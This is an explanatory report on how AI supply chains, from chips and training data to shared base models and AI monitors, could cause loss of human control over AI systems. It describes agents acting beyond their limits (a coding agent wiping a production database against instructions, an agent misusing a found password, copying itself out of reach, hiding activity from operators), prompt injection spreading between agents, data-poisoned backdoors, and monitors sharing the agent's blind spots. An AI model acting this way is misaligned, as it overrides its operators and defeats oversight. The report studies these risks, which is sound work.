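# Supply-chain dependencies as pathways to loss of control over AI systems

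## What an AI supply chain is and what losing control means

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations and components that contribute to building and running an AI system. Few companies make a whole system alone. One firm designs the chips, another manufactures them, others supply data, models and software, and many finished systems share the same suppliers. Loss of control, as regulators and safety researchers use the term, means roughly that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The supply chain affects control because the logs, permissions and monitoring software people use to steer and stop an AI system come from the same chain as the system itself.

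### From chip to deployer

A hypothetical insurance company with an ordinary AI supply chain uses an AI agent to maintain its claims software. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools with limited human supervision. This one reads bug reports, edits code, tests the changes and deploys them.

The AI supply chain starts with a chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both companies' most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure installs the chips in data centres and rents out their computing time. An AI developer needs that time to build a model, and running the model for its users takes more.

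The developer also needs data. It collects text and code from the web and buys further material from firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, whose human annotators write and grade examples. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, example after example, until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. These numbers are called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them has a copy of the model. Fine-tuning adapts a finished base model to a particular job through a shorter round of training on narrower material. In the insurer's case, a software vendor licensed a base model from a large developer, fine-tuned it on insurance code and sold the result.

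A model alone only produces output, so the vendor had to build an agent around it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders could detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control, divides an agent into hardware, a model with the software that orchestrates it, a memory, and the interfaces through which it acts. Much of the orchestrating software consists of packages that other people wrote, and those packages load further packages. The interfaces connect the agent to tools such as a code repository, a database, and a deployment system. The deployer, here the insurer, is last in the chain and gives the agent its passwords and instructions.

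*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of organisations and E is the set of links between them. A link (u, v) runs from a supplier u to a recipient v, so u is upstream of v and v is downstream of u. The descendants of u are all the organisations that can be reached from u by following links, in any number of steps. In one record in the paper's dataset, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, so a change at OpenAI could reach ByteDance through Microsoft.

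The graph also contains cycles. If the insurer's logs go back to the model developer, who trains the next model on them, the insurer is upstream of its own supplier. Investment can also be circular, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Within a cycle, every company is both upstream and downstream of the others, so those labels can't be used to locate where a problem began.

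Starting from 36 model developers, Cen and colleagues searched public documents and used a language model to extract the relationships in them. Filtering left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random records by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could not check the source for four of the others, and one had the wrong status. The recorded links therefore look fairly sound, but missing links are a bigger worry, because private deals leave no public document and the search terms were words like "partnership" and "acquisition". An insurer can depend on a volunteer's free software package without signing a partnership. A map of organisations will tend to miss that dependency, which a map of components would show.

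### Two definitions, and a change of wording

In the European Union, the reference text is the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which covers models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code defines loss of control as risks from humans losing the ability "to reliably direct ...". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rest of the passage, which lists possible origins such as misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. The passage sets no condition on how long the loss must last.

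The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepare with nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, uses a stricter definition. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), requires that AI systems come to operate outside of anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining ...". The executive summary of the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps that phrase, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, quotes a fuller definition from the same edition, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

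Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the 2025 wording did not address cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The fuller 2026 wording includes these cases. They are especially relevant to dependence on AI, because people may be able to switch off a system they rely on heavily with ease, but doing without it could be ruinous.

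Stix and colleagues also illustrate how the Code and the Safety Report differ with the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The event counts as loss of control under the Code because users could not reliably direct the agent, but not under the Safety Report because regaining control was simple. The executive summary of the Safety Report's 2026 edition states that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control in the report's stricter sense, a judgement based on evidence from before December 2025.

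The word "anyone" creates a second gap between the two texts, because a supply chain spreads control over several parties. The insurer can withdraw the agent's passwords but cannot alter its weights. The developer can alter the weights but may not know about the passwords, and the cloud company can cut the agent's power. An agent that has escaped the insurer's control may therefore still be within the cloud company's. If an attacker steers the agent through a tampered component, the attacker controls it, so the Safety Report's definition, read literally, does not apply even if the insurer is helpless.

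*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds its account on this relativity. It holds that control always belongs to a particular person or group and exists at a particular level, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. This helps correct the picture of a machine seizing power, but the definition is very broad, since a long power cut would deprive the insurer of control about as effectively as a rogue agent would.

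### Degrees of loss, active and passive

Since the definitions disagree about where to draw the line, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, which they place along two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting what it has already started.

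- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. People can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, above which a US government risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

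The team reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then converted dollars to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios is above that line at $30 billion, so none of them is a mere deviation. The researchers acknowledge that they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the graph's diagonal and both axes show the same information.

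That obscures mild harm that is very hard to undo, which supply chains can easily cause. The 2026 Safety Report notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter) after its release. A small flaw in such a model could persist for years without ever costing $1.4 billion.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a different scale, which rises to a level 5 where corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Checking whether corrective measures still work is probably the easier approach for a supply chain, because an engineer can test an off-switch without first estimating how much damage a catastrophe would do.

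Researchers also distinguish active from passive loss of control. It is active when an AI system circumvents or opposes human oversight. Passive loss of control happens when people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust the system, competitors are delegating to AI faster, or the system's decisions have become too complex to follow.

There is some evidence for active loss of control, but it is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness was that no study gave strong grounds for thinking its laboratory result would hold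 in real deployment. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, a generation behind the frontier by the researchers' account, so the verdict is weak evidence about newer ones.

They left out passive loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, describe how operators review an agent's output less critically as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The model has to be dependable for this to happen, but it doesn't have to be clever or deceptive.

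### The control loop

Barrett and colleagues use STAMP, an accident model from safety-critical industries, to show where a supplier could do damage. STAMP treats a system as a loop with four parts. A controller makes decisions, and an actuator carries them out. The controlled process is what the controller is meant to keep within safe limits. Feedback from sensors tells the controller what the process is doing. The controller also needs an accurate model of how the process behaves, or it will give the wrong commands even when it is working toward the right goal.

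At the insurer, the controller is the operations team, which can withdraw passwords, change the agent's instructions or shut the agent down. The controlled process is the agent together with the claims software, and the feedback consists of logs and alerts. A command can go wrong in four ways: the team fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Timing is especially difficult here because an agent can act much faster than a team can read its logs.

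Barrett and colleagues analyzed in detail only a simple loop in daily operation and left out effects between systems. Placing suppliers in the loop is therefore a small inference from their work.

| Dependency | Part of the loop it could disable | How it might happen at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Controlled process; means of action | A faulty chip corrupts the agent's calculations, or a failure at the cloud company takes down the console from which staff would stop it |
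| Training data and annotators | Controlled process | Planted or careless examples teach the model behaviour that nobody asked for |
| Base model | Controlled process and feedback | The agent and the AI monitor that checks it use the same model and have the same blind spot |
| Updates from the vendor | Controller's understanding | The agent changes overnight, and the team still expects yesterday's behaviour |
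| Software packages and tools | Means of action; feedback | A tampered package deletes log entries or blocks the shutdown command |
| Reliance on the agent's work | Controller | Managers see that they should stop the agent and decide that they cannot afford to |

The base model deserves the most suspicion because the same problem there can both cause a fault and keep people from noticing it. Reliance is unusual in a different way, because all the equipment works and people could shut the system down, but nobody does.

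### Three test cases

Suppose an earthquake closes a large chip factory. Chip prices rise, and the insurer's vendor has to postpone a bigger model. Every agent already running still obeys its operators, so this is not loss of control under the Code or the Safety Report. Chin and colleagues could correctly say that the vendor has lost some control over its own plans, but that is different from losing control of an AI system. A shortage could still weaken control indirectly. If the vendor runs short of computing time and switches off the monitor to keep the agent running, the operations team loses part of its feedback.

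A chatbot outage alone is best read as falling outside the Code's definition of loss of control. A very literal reading could include it, since nobody can direct a model that does not answer, but the model is doing nothing, its provider can still modify it or keep it switched off, and none of the origins that the Code lists is involved. The outage would count if the insurer's staff relied on the chatbot to read the agent's logs and send it commands, while the agent ran on another company's servers. The staff would then lose their feedback and means of action while the controlled process continued. Until they found another way to reach the agent, they would have lost control of it in the Code's sense. This would still fall far short of the Safety Report's threshold, because control would return when the chatbot service did.

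Suppose the agent, while looking for the cause of a bug, finds a password in an old file and uses it without authorisation to alter records at a partner bank. This counts as loss of control under the Code, even if the off-switch works, provided that losing any one of the three abilities is enough, which is how Stix and colleagues read the text. It does not count under the Safety Report as long as someone can cancel the password and stop the agent without excessive effort or damage. On the Apollo scale it is a deviation. So, probably, is the December 2025 incident described by Bollinger and colleagues, in which an AWS coding agent deleted a production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. The loss is active if the agent evades oversight by hiding the login from its operators. It is better described as passive if the login was in the logs for a month and nobody looked.

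This case could meet the higher bar in two ways. The agent might copy itself to machines that the insurer, the vendor and the cloud company cannot reach, which would leave no clear way to regain control. Or the agent might stay where it is, with a working off-switch, but the insurer might have become unable to pay claims without it. Only the fuller 2026 wording, which includes "extremely costly", covers the second possibility.

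## How a failure passes from one system to others

Many other companies buy from the insurer's suppliers, so a fault that costs the insurer control of its agent might also cost those companies control of theirs. The argument that this could happen on a large scale has four premises:

1. Many AI systems share upstream components.
2. A flaw in a shared component can reach the systems downstream without anyone noticing.
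3. Some such flaws weaken people's ability to direct, modify or stop a system.
4. The fallbacks that people would turn to have the same flaw.

If all four premises are true, and premises 2, 3 and 4 are true of the same flaw, one upstream failure could defeat control in many places at once. A model that gives a wrong date in every product that uses it satisfies premise 2 without threatening anyone's control, while a broken off-switch at one insurer satisfies premise 3 but doesn't affect other systems. Separate evidence for each premise therefore supports the conclusion less strongly than it appears to.

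### Objections to the premises

The first premise is the best documented. Cen and colleagues record Scale AI preparing or labelling training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, though some of these deals may have lapsed since the source documents appeared. But customers of the same supplier don't necessarily share a component. Scale AI may send each customer different data, and two firms that license the same base model may run versions with different fine-tuning and filters, so a flaw in one version may be absent from the other.

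One objection to the second premise is that wide use tests a model. Any of a million users might find a defect, and one repair then serves them all. This objection is strong for flaws that show up in ordinary use but weak for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a certain trigger is present. An attacker might plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data.

Such a flaw is also hard to trace upstream. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the builder of a component usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps theirs, but rarely knows how the parts further up interact. Suppose the insurer's vendor fine-tunes its model on a set of insurance code, unaware that the base model's developer had already trained on some of it. The model may be overconfident on the code it was trained on twice, and the vendor has no reason to check. Examining the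 finished model doesn't establish the cause, because different combinations of ingredients can produce the same behaviour. The paper also finds that when companies pass explanations of an AI decision along a chain, the explanations become less faithful as the chain gets longer and wider.

The third premise has the least evidence. Most flaws in a language model make its answers worse but do not stop people from shutting it down. The insurer's staff, for example, withdraw passwords through an ordinary access system, which still works when an agent makes mistakes about insurance code. A flaw threatens control only if it affects the control loop, for instance through the logs or the stop command. This is clearly possible, but the main studies of shared errors between models tested answers to questions and choices between responses, and did not test shutdown.

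Premise 4 is false when the fallback is crude enough. Cutting the power works regardless of what data the model was trained on, and a person reading the raw logs has different blind spots from a model. The premise is much more plausible when the fallback is itself an AI system, such as a monitor that checks the agent or a second model that takes over from the first.

### Four ways for a failure to spread

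In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a faulty component. Suppose ten insurers run agents on the same hosted model, and its developer ships an update that makes the model overlook the word "not" in long instructions. All ten agents start misbehaving on the same morning, even though they have had no contact with each other. If the developer withdraws the update, all ten recover.

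In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next to fail. Hopkins and colleagues sketch a hiring chain in which one tool turns scanned documents into text, a second extracts the relevant passages, a third predicts the candidate's quality and a fourth uses that prediction in hiring. If the first tool drops the line that lists a degree, the other three can work perfectly and still reject the wrong person. A check between any two tools could catch the error.

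An AI system built from an older one can inherit the older system's flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two models from Meta's Llama family, one for text and one that also handles images. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, probably because Meta built the image model on a closely related text model. Fixing the original model doesn't fix models already built from it. A flaw might also pass to a new model when developers train it on an older model's outputs.

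A self-spreading compromise copies itself from one system to another, as some malware does among software packages. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a bug report. An insurer's AI agent reads the report, follows the instruction, and pastes the same text into the bug reports of other projects, where other companies' agents read it. The compromise can spread between agents that have no supplier in common, as long as one reads what another has written. Deleting the first report doesn't stop the spread once the agent has passed the text on.

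One event can combine several of these mechanisms. Common causes and inheritance matter most for the four-premise argument because they can put the same flaw in an agent and its fallback from the start. A cascade or a self-spreading compromise requires a path from one to the other.

### Ten services and one shared cause

Suppose that ten services each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a tenth of each service's failure probability instead comes from one shared component whose failure stops all ten, then all ten fail together on at least 0.1% of days.

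Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula for this situation. With probability π, all m systems fail together. Otherwise each fails independently with probability α₀. The probability α that a given system fails, and the probability β that all of them do, are

α = π + (1 − π)α₀

β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

If α is 1% and π is 0.1%, α₀ is about 0.9%. The second term of β is then less than 10⁻²⁰, so β is approximately π, or 0.1%.

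| | Independent | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given service fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Probability that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.1% |

Sharing a dependency leaves average uptime unchanged and slightly reduces the number of days with any failure, because some failures now fall on the same day. But a day on which every service fails was practically impossible before and now happens about once every three years. Adding more services would not help, because β can never fall below π.

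In this example, the correlation between the failures of any two services is only about 0.1, which many people would take for near-independence. Chen also shows that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often three or more systems all fail together, because the same correlations are consistent with very different joint risks. A company that wants to know how often this happens has to count joint failures directly, which is difficult when they are rare. The one-tenth share in the example is an assumption, not a measurement of any real service.

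### Changes that a customer cannot undo

A shared component can also change unexpectedly while people are using it. Hopkins and colleagues call the resulting problem dispersed control. Their graph is like the one Cen and colleagues later drew, except that its nodes are components such as models and datasets. Each component v results from an operation h_v on its direct inputs. For the insurer's model, h_v is the vendor's fine-tuning of the base model, and the vendor can choose from only a limited set of such operations.

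Control over v is m-dispersed if the components up to m steps upstream of v could change in some way that no available choice of h_v can reverse. A party downstream cannot undo such a change by making changes of its own.

Suppose the developer replaces the base model with a version that sometimes keeps working after a user tells it to wait. The vendor can fine-tune again on different examples. If that restores the old behaviour, the vendor still has control in this respect. If nothing the vendor tries works, it has to persuade the developer to change the model or find another developer.

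The definition of dispersed control is very easy to satisfy, because it takes only one possible upstream change, however unlikely, after which the vendor could not restore the old behaviour exactly. A developer could in principle swap its model for one that produces gibberish, and fine-tuning could not fully repair that. Almost every product that relies on somebody else's model probably has dispersed control, so the label shows that a company is exposed but not how badly.

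The definition also leaves out some ways to avoid or limit a failure. A vendor with its own copy of an open-weight model can ignore the update, and a customer of a hosted model can change supplier. A customer who cannot restore an agent's behaviour may still be able to switch the agent off. Dispersed control mainly affects the ability to modify, which is one of the three abilities in the EU Code's definition of loss of control.

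### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model is a real fallback only if it fails on different inputs from the first. Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of this, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Random guessing would produce agreement of about 13% on the first leaderboard and 33% on the second, but the actual averages were 42% and 60%.

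Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same architecture. After the researchers allowed for these factors, more accurate models still made more similar mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A common ancestor, shared data or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could explain this. If the cause was a common ancestor or shared data, a map drawn from public documents would have missed the link.

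Such figures don't prove that a shared component is to blame, because some wrong answers are tempting enough for models to choose them independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often an attractive one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a correction that estimates how tempting each wrong option is from all the other models' answers, then looks for agreement beyond that. Shared mistakes make a fallback less useful to a company whatever their cause, but a regulator can fix them upstream only if they come from a shared component.

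Models still fail together when there are no tempting answer options. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems without answer options, and every model failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems that all of them attempted, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Its predictions matched the observed rate for pairs of models but fell further below it as the pool grew, as one would expect from a common cause like the one in the ten-services example. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model.

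Chen also asked 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. Without answer options, every model failed the same ten questions, but in multiple-choice form at least one model got each question right. This suggests that multiple-choice tests understate the risk of every model failing on the same question, since in a large pool at least one model usually guesses right, and agents at work rarely have four options to guess from.

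How much models fail together depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the same two models across 62 tasks, while a group of other models in that comparison averaged 0.90. A company therefore has to test models on its own work to learn how independent they are.

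### When one model judges another

The similarity of a judge to the model it judges is the closest available test of premise 4. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Two such models score 0, and a higher score means more overlap in their mistakes.

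Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Better models might be both more accurate and more similar to a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

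Kim and colleagues describe a simple mechanism in their judging test that could produce much of this. A judge that would itself give a wrong answer will accept that answer from another model. A monitor prone to the same error as the agent would accept the agent's mistake in the same way, although marking exam answers is a different task from spotting a dangerous action. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. They did not establish that similarity causes the judges' favouritism.

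The models in both studies are old, but newer ones show no sign of having become less alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked panels of model judges which of two responses was better. The first panel had ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the panel supplied about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. This number is given by n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation.

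The judges on another panel, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The experiment does not show why the errors were correlated.

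A low correlation between judges' votes can make a panel look more independent than it is. Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the panel's majority decisions got worse.

### Monoculture in hiring

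Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kim and colleagues simulated it in a labour market where each employer used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, around 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the increase is not necessarily all unfair, but it resembles the change in the tail in the ten-services example.

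Monoculture also had advantages. When simulated employers could make offers until they had filled their posts, using the same model meant that applicants who found a job got a more preferred one on average, because favoured candidates had more offers to choose from. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely under random ranking, so people with less time to apply lost less. Employers did best with the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection but also more alike.

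### What diversity costs

Buying different models partly solves the problem of shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote over three versions of agent-written software cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment it cites, combining models achieved less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent.

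A company that runs three models also pays for three, and the second and third may be worse than the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting does not reliably identify which one. Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models and found that voting was on average less accurate than the best member alone, by ten percentage points on hard questions. Among models of similar quality, mixing was more accurate than asking the best model several times, by an average of 2.7 points.

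Results for judges are just as mixed. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open-weight ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On a general test, its majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set of safety-related comparisons, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A cheap, weak judge may be worth having for oversight, but a company would need to test this on trusted examples from its own work.

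Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that moving a product designed around one model's quirks to another model can also be expensive, and that AI supply chains lack the redundancy that makes failures easier to isolate and correct. That redundancy would have to be in place before a failure, when it still seems wasteful.

Extra suppliers add risk when a failure at any one of them is enough to cause harm. If three companies' monitors each hold a copy of the agent's passwords, and each company has an independent 1% chance of a break-in, the chance that someone steals the passwords is almost 3%. Extra suppliers reduce risk when all of them have to fail before harm follows, as with several monitors that can each stop the agent. A second monitor should therefore have the power to halt the agent and as little other access as possible.

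Controls that don't use AI can also provide some independence. The insurer could set its access system to refuse any change to a partner bank's records without approval from a member of staff. That rule shares no training data with the agent and probably costs less than another model. However, it cannot detect whether an ordinary-looking code change is malicious, which is what companies want an AI monitor to do.

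## Chips: few makers, hidden faults and tampering

The insurer's agent, the monitor that checks it and any model that might replace it all run on chips, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Premise 1 therefore holds for chips about as firmly as for anything in the supply chain. Whether this endangers control depends on what goes wrong. The supply of new chips can stop, a chip can calculate wrongly, or someone can tamper with it. A closed factory and a tampered-with processor pose very different problems for someone trying to stop an agent, but discussions of chip dependence often fail to distinguish them.

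### From design software to data centre

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. A GPU starts as a description of what its circuits should do, which design software turns into a layout of billions of transistors. Chip designers rarely draw every part of a chip themselves, because they license some ready-made circuit blocks from other firms.

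A factory, or fab, then uses light to print the layout onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company makes machines that can supply it. Each wafer takes months to finish.

The processor also needs memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data travels a shorter distance. In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and HBM on a shared base with very dense wiring. Cheaper GPUs instead use GDDR memory, in separate chips on the circuit board.

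Firmware is software stored on a device's hardware. It starts the device and manages its memory and power. A server usually also has firmware on a small management computer, which lets staff restart the server remotely.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described the chip supply chain as "highly inelastic", meaning that output can't rise quickly when demand does. It identified design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a few companies dominate. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) put Nvidia's share of the GPU market at almost 90%.

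| Step | Main suppliers | If the largest one stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Fabs can still make existing designs, but new designs stall |
| Chip design | Nvidia (almost 90% of GPUs), AMD; Google for its own chips | Developers have to adapt their software to other chips |
| Lithography | ASML, the only maker of EUV machines | Fabs run the machines they have for as long as spare parts last |
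| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives | Most leading AI chips stop arriving within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two suppliers remain, with too little capacity |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC; Intel, ASE and Amkor have some capacity | Finished processors wait for assembly |
| Firmware | The chip designer and the server maker | Installed chips run on without security fixes |

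For a customer, the time it would take to replace a supplier matters more than that supplier's market share. Switching from one memory maker to another is hard but possible, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines. Cen and colleagues warn that such bottlenecks can turn a local shock into a system-wide one. Their map is most detailed around the model developers where their search began, so it is a weaker guide this far upstream.

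### When supply stops

As in the earlier earthquake example, a closed chip factory delays new models but leaves running agents under their operators' control. An installed chip needs electricity, cooling and software, none of which comes from the factory. Installed chips do break, however, so a long stoppage would eventually affect running systems. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its models, describes hardware failures interrupting training several times an hour on a system built from groups of 8,960 chips. Most interruptions don't destroy a chip, and Google's software lost only tens of seconds each time by continuing with fewer machines. A data centre without replacements would therefore probably shrink slowly, so the operator would have time to choose which services to keep and could keep the monitors.

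A supply stop therefore gives the argument almost no direct support. Premise 2 concerns flaws that spread unnoticed, and everybody would notice a supply stop. Nor does a supply stop support premise 3, because a missing chip cannot make an agent disobey.

Chip scarcity could erode control indirectly by leading operators to use hardware they haven't properly tested. Documented testing practices make this somewhat plausible. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, describe how a cloud company checks its servers with stress tests and a small training run whose correct results it already knows. The company can run these checks only while no customer is using the machine, so a long queue of customers would give it a reason to shorten them.

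Operators also give up protection to gain capacity. GPUs with GDDR memory can use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a corrupted value. Lin and colleagues found in *GPUHammer* that ECC slowed machine-learning work by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Systems with these GPUs leave ECC off by default. When Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) rented three kinds of Nvidia GPU from a cloud provider for *GPUThor*, ECC was off and the provider gave them no way to turn it on.

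Running the remaining chips harder could add to the problem. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, demanding training jobs can bring out defects in marginal hardware that would probably have passed the factory's stress tests.

None of this shows that a shortage has caused an operator to lower its standards. Scarcity could also reduce the risk, since a company that can't replace its chips has more reason to look after them, and a delay to larger models gives people more time to learn to control the present ones. Even if shortages do lower standards, the result is more machines that calculate wrongly, so the added risk depends on how much damage those errors do.

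### Chips that compute wrongly

Many faulty chips crash, which is easy to spot, but some return wrong results with no sign of an error, a problem called silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in ordinary processors at Facebook, where the team had tested hundreds of thousands of machines. Engineers could take months to track down one such fault. The usual cause is a manufacturing defect that produces errors only at certain temperatures, under certain workloads, or after the chip has aged.

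These faults occur regularly in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report that silent corruption interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, and Google's estimate that it occurred once every week or two with the first Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption or other numerical problems. Staff often had to investigate these by hand.

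During Gemini 2.5's training, Google's software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The true rate could be higher, because a corrupted step that looked normal would not have been repeated.

Ma and colleagues tested how such faults affect a model. They paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's checks with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model on the same data with software that forced identical calculations, so any difference had to come from the hardware. In the worst case, the error in a single training step was 5.1% of the size of the correct update. Within each pair, the models' weights drifted steadily apart, but the training loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions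 are and is the number engineers watch most closely, stayed almost identical.

The team also fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on six question-answering tasks. On a reading-comprehension test, the healthy machine produced a model with 90.8% accuracy, while one faulty machine produced a model with 0% because the model's loss jumped just before training ended. The same faulty machine produced a normal model on a science test. Most of the faulty machines changed about as many answers as reshuffling the training data would have, and developers routinely reshuffle data without concern.

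Each of these small experiments ran on one server. In a real run with thousands of chips, one bad chip contributes a smaller part of each update, but the run also lasts much longer.

The most worrying result comes from *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which injected faults into two models with fewer than 140 million weights. Each experiment flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers, in 1% of training steps. Faults in most parts of the model caused a visible jump in the loss, and later training largely repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest error at the end. Engineers who watch for jumps in the loss would therefore tend to miss the most damaging faults.

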